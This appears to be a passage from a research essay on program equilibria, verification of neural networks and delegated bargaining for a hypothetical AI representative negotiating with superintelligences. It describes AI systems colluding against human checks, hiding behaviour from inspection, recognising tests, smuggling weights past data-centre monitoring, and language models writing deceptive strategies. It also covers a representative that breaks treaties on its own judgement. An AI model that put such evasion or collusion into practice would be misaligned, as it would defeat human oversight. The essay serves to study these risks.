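| CIMCIC | It can prove that if it cooperates, the other will too | FairBot, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that the other will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector | FairBot, CIMCIC, and grounded FairBot if its standard is loose enough |
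| Grounded FairBot | With probability ε, and otherwise whenever its simulation of the other cooperates | FairBot, CIMCIC, and PrudentBot on the same condition |

The match between FairBot and grounded FairBot shows why such different methods are compatible. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that grounded FairBot will, and grounded FairBot copies FairBot's move. So the statement "grounded FairBot cooperates" would be true if it had a proof, and Löb's theorem applies again.

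PrudentBot needs an adjustment because grounded FairBot cooperates with every program, even a constant defector, with probability at least ε. If PrudentBot required certain defection against a constant defector, it would treat grounded FairBot as exploitable. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept any program that would defect against a constant defector with at least a set probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε for grounded FairBot to qualify. If ε is 0.1 and PrudentBot requires 95 percent, grounded FairBot falls short by five percentage points. PrudentBot then defects, and grounded FairBot defects in return 90 percent of the time, even though each program cooperates with copies of itself.

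These results are mostly good news for the idea of a representative, because it wouldn't have to share its counterpart's design. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma everyone agrees on what counts as cooperating, while a treaty among superintelligences would offer many ways to cooperate slightly wrongly. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says that robustness in this literature is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition. He thinks it clear that the outcome should still be good if one side cooperates in slightly the wrong way, but unclear which deviations should count as harmless and how much a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 percent of the time. Critch and colleagues describe a game with just one extra move, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They left open how to build a program that aims first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual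 defection, and encroaches only if both fail.

### More than two parties

Simulation becomes harder as the number of parties grows, and Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences plus humanity. With three players, a grounded FairBot would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two others, and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, this process may never stop. If ε is 0.1, the chance that it stops is at most one in nine.

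The solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates so that they run fewer levels. The simulations therefore eventually stop, and the programs can punish a defector together.

Programs that each draw their own random numbers can also be made to halt, but they have trouble coordinating a punishment. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does. One lawyer can't stop a defector. If several pirates defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each, so the other two can't deter the first pirate by defecting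 too. They can deter him only by both hiring lawyers at the same time.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three times out of four. The other two programs can simulate it, but the simulations don't show whether it will defect in the real run. At best, each hires a lawyer three quarters of the time, independently of the other, so both hire one only nine times out of sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the other two defect as a punishment, he still averages more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how the programs stop, no design that relies only on simulation can keep the equal split stable without shared random numbers.

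This problem doesn't arise in games where each player's move adds to or subtracts from everyone's payoff separately, with no bonus for acting together, so independent random numbers are enough in those games. But humans would probably depend on allies to punish a strong party that broke a treaty, which requires acting together. The parties would then need a source of random numbers that they all trusted not to be rigged, or a method other than simulation.

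### Many equilibria, some of them lopsided

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria. Game theorists use this name for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. An outcome can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently and each gets at least their *minimax* payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that much.

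To produce one of these outcomes, each player hands in a program that plays an agreed part if the others have handed in the agreed programs, and punishes them otherwise. The agreed parts needn't be equal; for example, A could always cooperate while B cooperates only some of the time.

| How often B cooperates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
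| 50% | 1 | 2.5 |

Every row is a program equilibrium. In the 60 percent row, for example, A gets only 1.2, but if A hands in a different program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The lopsided deals are also wasteful, since A loses more than B gains at each step down the table.

Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee anyone a fair share. A representative could get humans into the deal and still end up with the 60 percent row. Humans might do much worse if the weapon-finder described earlier existed. Their minimax payoff is what they would get if the other parties did their worst, so if the other parties can kill everyone, the theorem guarantees humans almost nothing.

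The sturdier programs avoid this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where FairBot and its relatives all settle on 2 each, because the game has one obvious fair deal. In a negotiation over territory or energy, each side could write a FairBot that accepts only that side's preferred division. Two such programs would prove that they disagree, and both sides would get nothing. The principals would still have to agree on a division, perhaps through the instructions they gave their representatives.

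Readable code also helps AI systems cooperate against humans. Duclaux and colleagues study program games largely because they worry that AI systems meant to check one another will collude, and they use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of collusion. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. Requiring all advanced AI systems to be open to inspection by one another might let a human representative join the deal, but it would also make it easier for one system to bribe another, as in Yudkowsky's example of the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker.

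### What the model assumes

Each program in these games receives the other's complete and exact code. If a player could always swap in a program that behaved differently but looked the same to the other side, nobody could reward good behaviour or punish bad. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game (leaving aside equilibria where players choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. When the parties see only part of each other, the outcome depends on what the hidden part could change.

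Readers of the code also have to be able to work out what the program will do. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs only checked whether an opponent's code contained particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway. Language models may be able to read code more intelligently, without formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a method that uses them as approximate interpreters to infer what an opponent's code means. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about programs in such games, which is higher than the 75 percent accuracy that was enough for cooperation in the earlier example. But we can't infer from a test score how often a model would correctly interpret code that a more capable system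 had written to mislead it.

Finally, the code that each side reads has to be the code that runs. The rules of a program game ensure this, because players submit their programs to be run and can't change or withdraw them afterwards. Superintelligences would have no such guarantee unless someone built a way to enforce it. A counterpart could show one program and run another, run the honest program until a critical moment and then switch, or keep a second system elsewhere with different instructions. Humans could also do all of this, so a counterpart would have the same reasons to doubt their representative.

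## What a counterpart could verify about a neural network

A real representative would probably be a large neural network. Its behaviour would depend on billions of weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. A counterpart could read every weight and still not know what the network would do. One sceptic compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

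Program games take three facts for granted that a counterpart would have to establish separately for a neural network:

1. *Identity.* The network that humans showed it is the one now running.
2. *Conduct.* That network will act as promised.
3. *Control.* The counterpart knows who can change the network, replace it or give it new instructions.

Verifying one fact about a neural network doesn't verify the others. A counterpart might know for certain which network signed a treaty but have no idea whether that network keeps its word. Or it might know that the network is perfectly honest, but also that its owners could replace it tomorrow.

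### Is this the network that is running?

One way to establish identity is hardware attestation. A chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into it. The counterpart then has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes a white paper in which Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the protection its H100 chips offer. This gap is serious here because humans would presumably have the representative's chips in their own buildings, where they could open them up.

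A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the chip. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The network's owner publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same fingerprint.
2. The network receives a prompt and writes a reply.
3. The owner's computer produces a proof that a network with those weights, given that prompt, writes exactly that reply.
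4. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

This is difficult because ordinary networks round their calculations, so the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Solberg therefore converts the network to use only whole numbers, so that every step has one correct answer. With a model of about 32 billion weights, proving the computation on a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) took one graphics processor 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one ordinary processor core.

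The converted network doesn't behave exactly like the original. On one standard set of texts, the two ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3 percent of positions. Humans would therefore have to test the converted version, since that is the one they would send to represent them.

Sable also covers random choices. The random numbers depend on a value that the other side supplies, so the owner can't keep drawing until the network gives a convenient answer. This could help with the coalition problem in the previous section, where parties needed random numbers that nobody had rigged.

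Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, an Anthropic system that keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with about 400 billion weights. By default, though, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, and it doesn't check random choices. Other researchers gain speed by checking only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proof shows only the values along a path through the network, so it would presumably miss a false step elsewhere.

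Humans could already attach a proof of origin to a treaty of a few thousand words produced by a network of today's size, and the cost would be trivial compared with the treaty's stakes. A superintelligence might be much larger, but using fifty times the original computation would still be acceptable for its few most important messages.

### What else is running?

A proof of origin covers one message. It doesn't show whether humans have a second system elsewhere with different instructions, which a counterpart would care about just as much.

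Researchers working on treaties between states have proposed ways to monitor a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between the computers and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network cables to record traffic. Inspectors would check a random sample of the records in a facility with no outside connection, for example to confirm that the data centre runs only approved models.

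A determined cheat could evade such monitoring in several ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that malicious chips could exchange data without logging it, and that someone could smuggle out the weights of a forbidden model inside output that looks harmless.

Even perfect monitoring would cover only the places inspectors know about. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), inspectors who can account for nearly all the significant work in a data centre can also conclude that no significant forbidden work took place there. The counterpart would want the same assurance about every computer on Earth. It might be better than human inspectors at finding hidden data centres, but it would have more to fear from one it missed.

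### Will it act as promised?

The strongest evidence about conduct would be a formal proof that the network always keeps a certain promise. As of 2026, nobody can produce one for a large network. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers formal verification hopeless in practice even for general computer programs written by an adversary. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations do, may eventually let a counterpart do better than guess. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help AI systems reason about each other, but say much work remains to get from their toy programs to large networks.

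Testing is easier, since a counterpart with a copy of the representative could run it through millions of imaginary negotiations. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player tested only on a fixed set of inputs can behave differently on every other input without being caught. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the network can't distinguish the real situation from a test. Today's models already identify some tests as likely tests, and a more capable representative would presumably detect more of them. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, the maker of some kinds of model can hide behaviour in them that no efficient inspection would find.

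Testing and interpretability also require access that humans might not want to give. A counterpart that could run the representative freely could learn the worst offer it would accept. FlashProve's hidden weights would prevent this, but they would also prevent the counterpart from examining the network's conduct. As a compromise, the counterpart's software could inspect the weights in a sealed facility and send out only a verdict. Humans would then have to make sure the verdict carried no hidden message, which might be difficult if a superintelligence had written the software.

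### Cooperating on a belief about the other side

A counterpart would likely end up with a probability that the representative will keep its word. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to this case. Each program receives a *belief* in place of its opponent's code. The belief gives a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted.

Let Σ be the set of allowed programs. A *transparency map* τ turns each program π in Σ into a belief τ(π), and the other side's program receives only this belief. Under full transparency, τ(π) puts probability 1 on π. Under no transparency, τ(π) is the same for every π, so it gives no information about the opponent's choice.

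The original FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. The version adapted to this setting adds up the probabilities of the programs in its belief that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its *caution*. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to another FairBot, 0.2 to a program that always cooperates and 0.1 to one that always defects. The total is 0.9, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.95. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, because its opponent may turn out to be the defector.

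Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief about the opponent removes. Programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike against most opponents in one set of experiments, and if they had similar code in another. They calculated the equilibria for each level of transparency and caution, and also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

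Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and behavioural information, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about code. With caution at 1, the threshold was complete transparency for both kinds of information. Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling.

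These results depend partly on an assumption about an open problem in logic about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single clean threshold.

We can infer little about superintelligences from the thresholds. Each program in the experiment has exact information about how all eight of its possible opponents behave, whereas nobody could list all the networks that humans might send. The effect of caution is more likely to apply to superintelligences. A party that could lose everything by trusting the wrong partner has reason to be very cautious, so the deals that matter most to humans are probably those where partial knowledge helps least. The parties could divide a large trade or handover of territory into small steps and take less risk at each one, but this would not work for a promise never to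 use a weapon that kills everyone.

### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Experiments with today's language models give some idea of how well AI systems judge one another without formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 84 percent of the time, even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that used random choices.

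The researchers then had copies of one model write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. After each round, the copies read their opponent's last program and rewrote their own. Some copies were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceivers made much use of feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead a reader. They took some advantage of the honest copies but didn't score much better than their opponents overall. This is mildly encouraging, but the copies were equally capable and saw each other's complete code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and relied more on past behaviour later, but a representative signing one irreversible treaty would have no such history.

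Glass uses plain-English descriptions of strategies instead of code. In his game, one player holds a sum of money and, after reading a description of the other player's strategy, either splits the money or keeps it all. A language model works out what each strategy implies. Among nine strategies, one that shares only with players who would share with it scored highest. The strategy that always shares came second to last, and the one that always keeps the money came last.

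With the stakes Glass chose, a player gains about five times as much when another player shares with it as it loses when it shares, so it is worth being generous in a few doubtful cases to make sure that others recognise its strategy as cooperative. However, the language model applies each description faithfully, so nobody can write a kind description and then behave badly. Players also take turns holding the money, whereas a permanently weak humanity wouldn't get a turn.

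Language models can also cooperate on much weaker evidence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma was to them. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. One model defected at every score. Another cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and stopped cooperating above that.

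The reasoning behind this can be sound, since a player who expects its opponent to make the same choice does better by cooperating. But two of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested responded even to random scores, and three cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. A superintelligent counterpart would probably be harder to persuade. The weakness is more worrying in humanity's own representative, which might trust a counterpart because of a meaningless score.

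Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's setup suggests that the representative could make its conduct easier to verify by writing a short program to carry out the treaty. The counterpart would then have to understand only that program. But the program would need real control over whatever the treaty covered. If the network could still launch a weapon by some other route, the counterpart would have to understand the network too.

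### Who can change it?

The commitment that Sable uses lets a counterpart detect changes to the representative's weights, because an altered network can no longer produce valid proofs. To prevent such changes, the parties would also need some kind of lock. noze describes an early research sketch by Anthropic and Pattern Labs in which a security chip measures each stage of a computer's start-up, and a separate server releases the necessary keys only if the measurements are right. Whoever controls the key server decides what the computer can run. If humans controlled it alone, a counterpart would gain very little. If each side held half of every key, neither could start an altered representative without the other, but either could also keep the representative from starting.

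Humans could also change what the representative does without editing its weights. New instructions or a false report about what the counterpart had done might be enough. Sable's proofs specify the prompt, so a counterpart that could see the prompt would know what the representative had been told, but not whether it was true.

Physical safeguards have similar limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a data centre that both sides trust, with on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world. Such staff might stop a technician from replacing the weights, but not a government from cutting off the power or bombing the building. Being switched off would prevent a representative from keeping a promise to defend an ally, but not from keeping a promise never to attack.

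All of this is harder if the representative is corrigible, because humans have then deliberately kept the power to change it.

### Does it help to prove that the representative is aligned?

A counterpart needs to know what the representative will do, not whether it cares about humans. If the promise is to leave the counterpart's factories alone, an AI that only wants to make staples but will certainly keep the promise is as good a partner as one devoted to human welfare.

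The devoted system may even be a worse partner, because its behaviour depends on what its principals want, and they can change their minds. Suppose humans sign away half the solar system and their grandchildren want it back. A representative that follows the wishes of living humans would break the treaty. If it followed the signatories' wishes instead, it would keep the treaty, but the grandchildren might reasonably deny that it was aligned with them. Humans can also be persuaded to change their minds, perhaps by another superintelligence that would benefit if the treaty collapsed. Even with perfect proof of alignment, a counterpart would therefore still have to predict what several billion people will want.

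A representative that pursued human welfare by its own judgement would break the treaty, even without instructions, as soon as doing so helped humans enough. Stronger evidence of its devotion to humans would therefore make a counterpart trust it less to keep the treaty.

Humans often want to keep their promises, and an aligned representative would share that wish. But a counterpart can't inspect the wish, and governments have often abandoned treaties that became inconvenient. The counterpart would be safer relying on something narrower, such as a fixed part of the representative that keeps certain promises whatever its principals later want. Alignment would still matter before the promise is made, because it would help humans get terms worth being bound by.

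Alignment could also help the counterpart choose its offers. If the representative's aims are human aims, humans are more likely to accept the agreement and less likely to sabotage it. This gives the counterpart a reason to negotiate with the representative, but it would need a separate reason to trust the representative.

### Building a new system together

The two sides could instead build a new system together and give it the power to enforce the agreement. They would first agree on its code, its training data and what it should do. They would then train it in a facility both could watch, so neither would have to believe the other's account of how it was made.

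Researchers have proposed some of the necessary tools for checking ordinary training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating a small part of a run in a trusted data centre to see whether it produces the expected weights. It estimates that this is one to six years away, partly because the parties would struggle to trust existing chips. It also warns that inspectors may be unable to rule out a different training history that led to the same weights. Two parties that watched the whole run would have much less reason to worry about a false history. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes special hardware that could also certify how much computing power the run used, whether it used certain kinds of data and how the model scored on agreed tests.

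Joint construction would do much to settle identity and control, since both sides would know which system they had built and neither would own it. It would do less to show how the system would behave. Developers who choose every ingredient of a model still can't be sure of its behavior, and two developers watching each other wouldn't know more. The two sides here are also unequal, and a superintelligence might suggest training data or a line of code whose consequences no human could foresee.

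Humans would therefore want an AI system of their own to watch the construction. That system would still have to be aligned and very capable, but its job would be easier than a representative's. It would have to detect tricks but not bargain or make binding promises, and only humans would have to trust it. The counterpart could regard it as an enemy and still rely on the jointly built system. No single machine would then have to be both loyal to humans and reliable towards others.

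### When the other side understands your representative better than you do

Humans would know their representative mainly through tests, monitoring and its developers' assurances. A superintelligent counterpart might be able to learn much more from the representative's weights. The counterpart could then know before the humans did whether the representative would betray them, and what offer would persuade it to do so.

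Humans couldn't rely on the counterpart's own account of what it had found, because a counterpart that had discovered how to bribe the representative would have good reason to call it loyal. Some findings would be easier to believe, since a flaw that is hard to discover can be easy to demonstrate. If the counterpart supplied an input that made the representative lie, humans could check by running that input on their own copy. But such demonstrations couldn't show that no flaws remained, and the counterpart would choose which ones to reveal. It might point out a flaw that made the representative too stubborn and keep quiet about one that made it easy to bribe.

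Rivalry among the counterparts could help. If one superintelligence found a way to bribe the representative, another might warn the humans to spoil the deal, though it might instead prefer a share of the bribe.

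## Delegated bargaining and the instructions a representative is given

Even if a counterpart could verify everything about a representative, the outcome would still depend on the instructions humans had given that representative. Those instructions set the representative's aims and, if the counterpart can see them, also change what the counterpart offers. Economists have studied this second effect since the 1950s under the name strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent, or an agent's orders, partly for their effect on the other side.

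### Tying an agent's hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He imagines a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the buyer's agent has authority to pay at most $16,000, and the board of directors that set this limit can't meet again for months. A seller who knows all this, and who would rather have $16,000 than no sale, has to accept that price.

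A party can get a larger share by sending an agent with orders to refuse low offers, provided the other side sees those orders. Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide. A proposes a split in whole units, and if B refuses it, both get nothing. When B decides for itself, it accepts 1 because 1 is better than 0, so A offers 1 and keeps 9. Now suppose B sends an agent with orders to refuse anything under 9. A sees the orders and offers 9, so B's share rises from 1 to 9 even though B is no stronger than before.

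This works only under three conditions:

- *A can see the orders.* Otherwise A offers 1 as before, the agent refuses, and both get nothing.
- *B can't withdraw them.* Otherwise A offers 1 and waits, because B will call off its agent sooner than go home with nothing.
- *A hasn't done the same.* If A's agent has orders to keep at least 9, the two agents demand 18 units out of 10, and both sides get nothing.

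Schelling illustrates the third condition with bargainers who make binding offers by post. Each may sign a final demand before the other's letter arrives, and then no deal is possible. AI systems that read each other's code could face the same problem if verification takes time, since two systems might each commit to demanding 60 percent before either learned of the other's demand. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting, though it could also let agents verify cooperative ones.

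John Vickers and other economists developed the idea in the 1980s for firms whose owners hire managers. The results did little to settle who gets what. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) obtained a partial folk theorem, like the one for program games, for players who send delegates to a game played only once.

Instructions that the other side can't see are usually less useful. Katz (1991, *Game-Playing Agents*) argues that they can't serve as commitments if everyone knows that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them. When those conditions fail, Katz finds that terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit him. For example, an agent whose pay drops sharply if he settles below a certain price has his own reason to hold out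 for that price.

An aligned representative wants what its principals want, which is close to the case in which hidden orders fail. Humans would gain nothing by secretly telling it to be tough. To benefit from toughness, they would have to show the counterpart its orders or send a representative known to be somewhat stubborn even without such orders.

Even visible orders may fail if somebody can cancel them. In another of Schelling's examples, the house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Similarly, if a company or a legislature could release humanity's representative from its orders, a counterpart would try to bargain with that body instead. Schelling observes that it can help to be unreachable, but that may be hard for humans who share a planet with a superintelligence.

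### Better instructions for both sides

Instructing a representative to bargain hard is dangerous if both sides can do it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to the instructions that neither side has reason to regret. Their model is the formal model closest to the idea of an AI representative for humanity. In it, principals hand a decision to representatives whose judgement they trust more than their own but whose actions they can't predict.

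The main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative who comes with or without an army and either demands the desert or refrains. Aliceland's payoff is first in each cell.

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
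| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bringing an army is better for each side whatever the other does, so both representatives bring one, which leaves only the four cells at the top left. In those cells, each side wants to demand while the other refrains, and if both demand, they fight a war in which each loses 3. Even clever representatives may still end up in this war, because nothing in the game determines which of them should back down.

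A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement guarantees that no principal ends up worse off, however the representatives would have played. In the Demand Game, both countries can achieve one by giving their representatives two new orders:

1. Leave the army at home.
2. If both sides demand the desert, treat the result as if it were worth −3 to us.

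The second order is false, since two unarmed demands are really worth 1 to each country. But it gives the representatives the same choice and the same payoffs as before, so they should settle it the same way.

| What the representatives would have done with armies | Payoffs | Payoffs if they do the same without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
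| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new orders replace war with a harmless quarrel and change nothing else. Suppose that without them each representative would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. War would then break out one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff would be 0.75. Under the new orders, the average is 1. If the representatives would always have fought, each country gains 4, and if they would never have fought, neither gains nor loses. The two governments don't need to know which of these cases holds.

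The first order wouldn't be safe without the false payoff. Two unarmed representatives who knew the real payoffs would both demand, because demanding would be better whatever the other side did. Each country would then get 1 for certain, so a country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would get 1 instead of 2.

Each country's orders must also depend on the other's. If only Bobbesia disarmed, Aliceland could send an army and get a payoff of 5. So each government tells its representative to follow the new orders if the other government has given the same ones, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium if the representatives' default play gives each side at least its minimax payoff.

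For a weak party, these orders have a big advantage over an agent who refuses anything under 9. B's gain of 8 came out of A's share, whereas the gain here comes from avoiding war, so the stronger side has no reason to resist. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a player who can commit first shouldn't count on the other side to accept a tiny share, because the other side may have committed itself to retaliate against such tactics. In experiments on dividing a sum of money, people often end up with an equal split.

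Sometimes only one side needs to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and one guards it because the other would otherwise steal it. The second robot's owner can order it not to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary and leaves both owners better off. The owner must also adjust that robot's payoffs so that the two robots settle their remaining disagreement, over which project to work on, as they would have before. Humans could in principle change their own representative's instructions in this way even if the counterpart were unable or unwilling to alter itself.

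### What the guarantee depends on

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about how representatives behave. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change what they choose. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

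Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the first assumption becomes implausible if representatives can make further commitments or hire representatives of their own. Superintelligences could presumably do both. The second assumption ignores context. A representative might find it natural to yield land to an army but not to a lone ambassador, even if the payoffs are identical.

A third assumption is that the representatives have no conflicting interests and follow their orders. This is awkward for an aligned representative, because Aliceland's representative has to act as though a harmless quarrel were a war. If it only wants what is good for Aliceland, it knows that two unarmed demands are worth 1 and has reason to demand every time. It would have to understand that Aliceland benefits from a representative who sticks to the false payoff, and do so even when ignoring that payoff would be better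 for Aliceland. A counterpart would want evidence that the representative sticks to it.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a version that needs no false payoffs. The players first promise what they will really do for each possible result of a contest, then hold the contest on paper. One example is a form of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both dare, they get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 never chooses to concede, because swerving is always better.

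Promises make the unused option valuable. If Player 1 dares in the paper game and Player 2 swerves, Player 2 concedes in the real game and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 units, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With suitable promises for the other results, every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 4. The players should therefore play the paper game as they would have played the real one, and they do at least as well in every outcome.

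Fewer games can be improved when the payoffs must be honest. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if two players can destroy some of their own resources but can't pay each other, and default play has two different efficient results, then no improvement can keep the game's structure. (A result is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.) The Demand Game has no such improvement, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both efficient. If an outsider buys a contract tied to the result of the paper game, improvements become possible in nearly every game that isn't zero-sum. But in a bargain over the whole future, there may be no outsider with enough resources to buy the contract.

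*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes another requirement by building safe improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards. A counterpart might then not need to read a representative's weights beforehand. This would be much less useful where breaking a commitment kills the counterpart, who could then no longer object.

### Choosing among safe improvements

A game may have several safe improvements, and the two sides may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an extra unarmed option that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides choose it. Aliceland prefers the improvement that uses this option and Bobbesia prefers the original one, so they must bargain again, this time over which one to adopt. One answer is to accept whichever safe improvement the other side demands, since even the less attractive one prevents the war.

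Insisting on safety can also rule out good deals. In another of their games, the representatives may settle on 4 for one side and 0 for the other, or the reverse, although 3 each is available. If the two lopsided results are equally likely, each side averages 2 and would gain on average by agreeing on 3 each. That agreement isn't safe, because the side that would have got 4 loses by it. Safe improvements can also be hard to find. Deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for all large games, though it becomes easy if the representatives can hold the contest on paper first.

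DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a partial solution for programs that read each other's code. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer, they let the principals have definite beliefs about what the other side will do. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals.

| Both assistants choose | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
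|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each principal is confident that the other will give way, each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, and nobody meets. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. Each program works out what the two original strategies would produce. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's code. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome that is on both. Otherwise, they go back to their original strategies.

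A principal might fear that the other side will see its willingness to renegotiate as weakness and bargain harder. The proof assumes that this doesn't happen. Under this and similar assumptions, no principal loses by accepting any improvement that brings each side up to its floor, which is the worst payoff that side gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game each side's floor is 1, so the assistants avoid the missed meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the method can't guarantee more, because it is always possible that the two sides hold beliefs that leave them at their floors.

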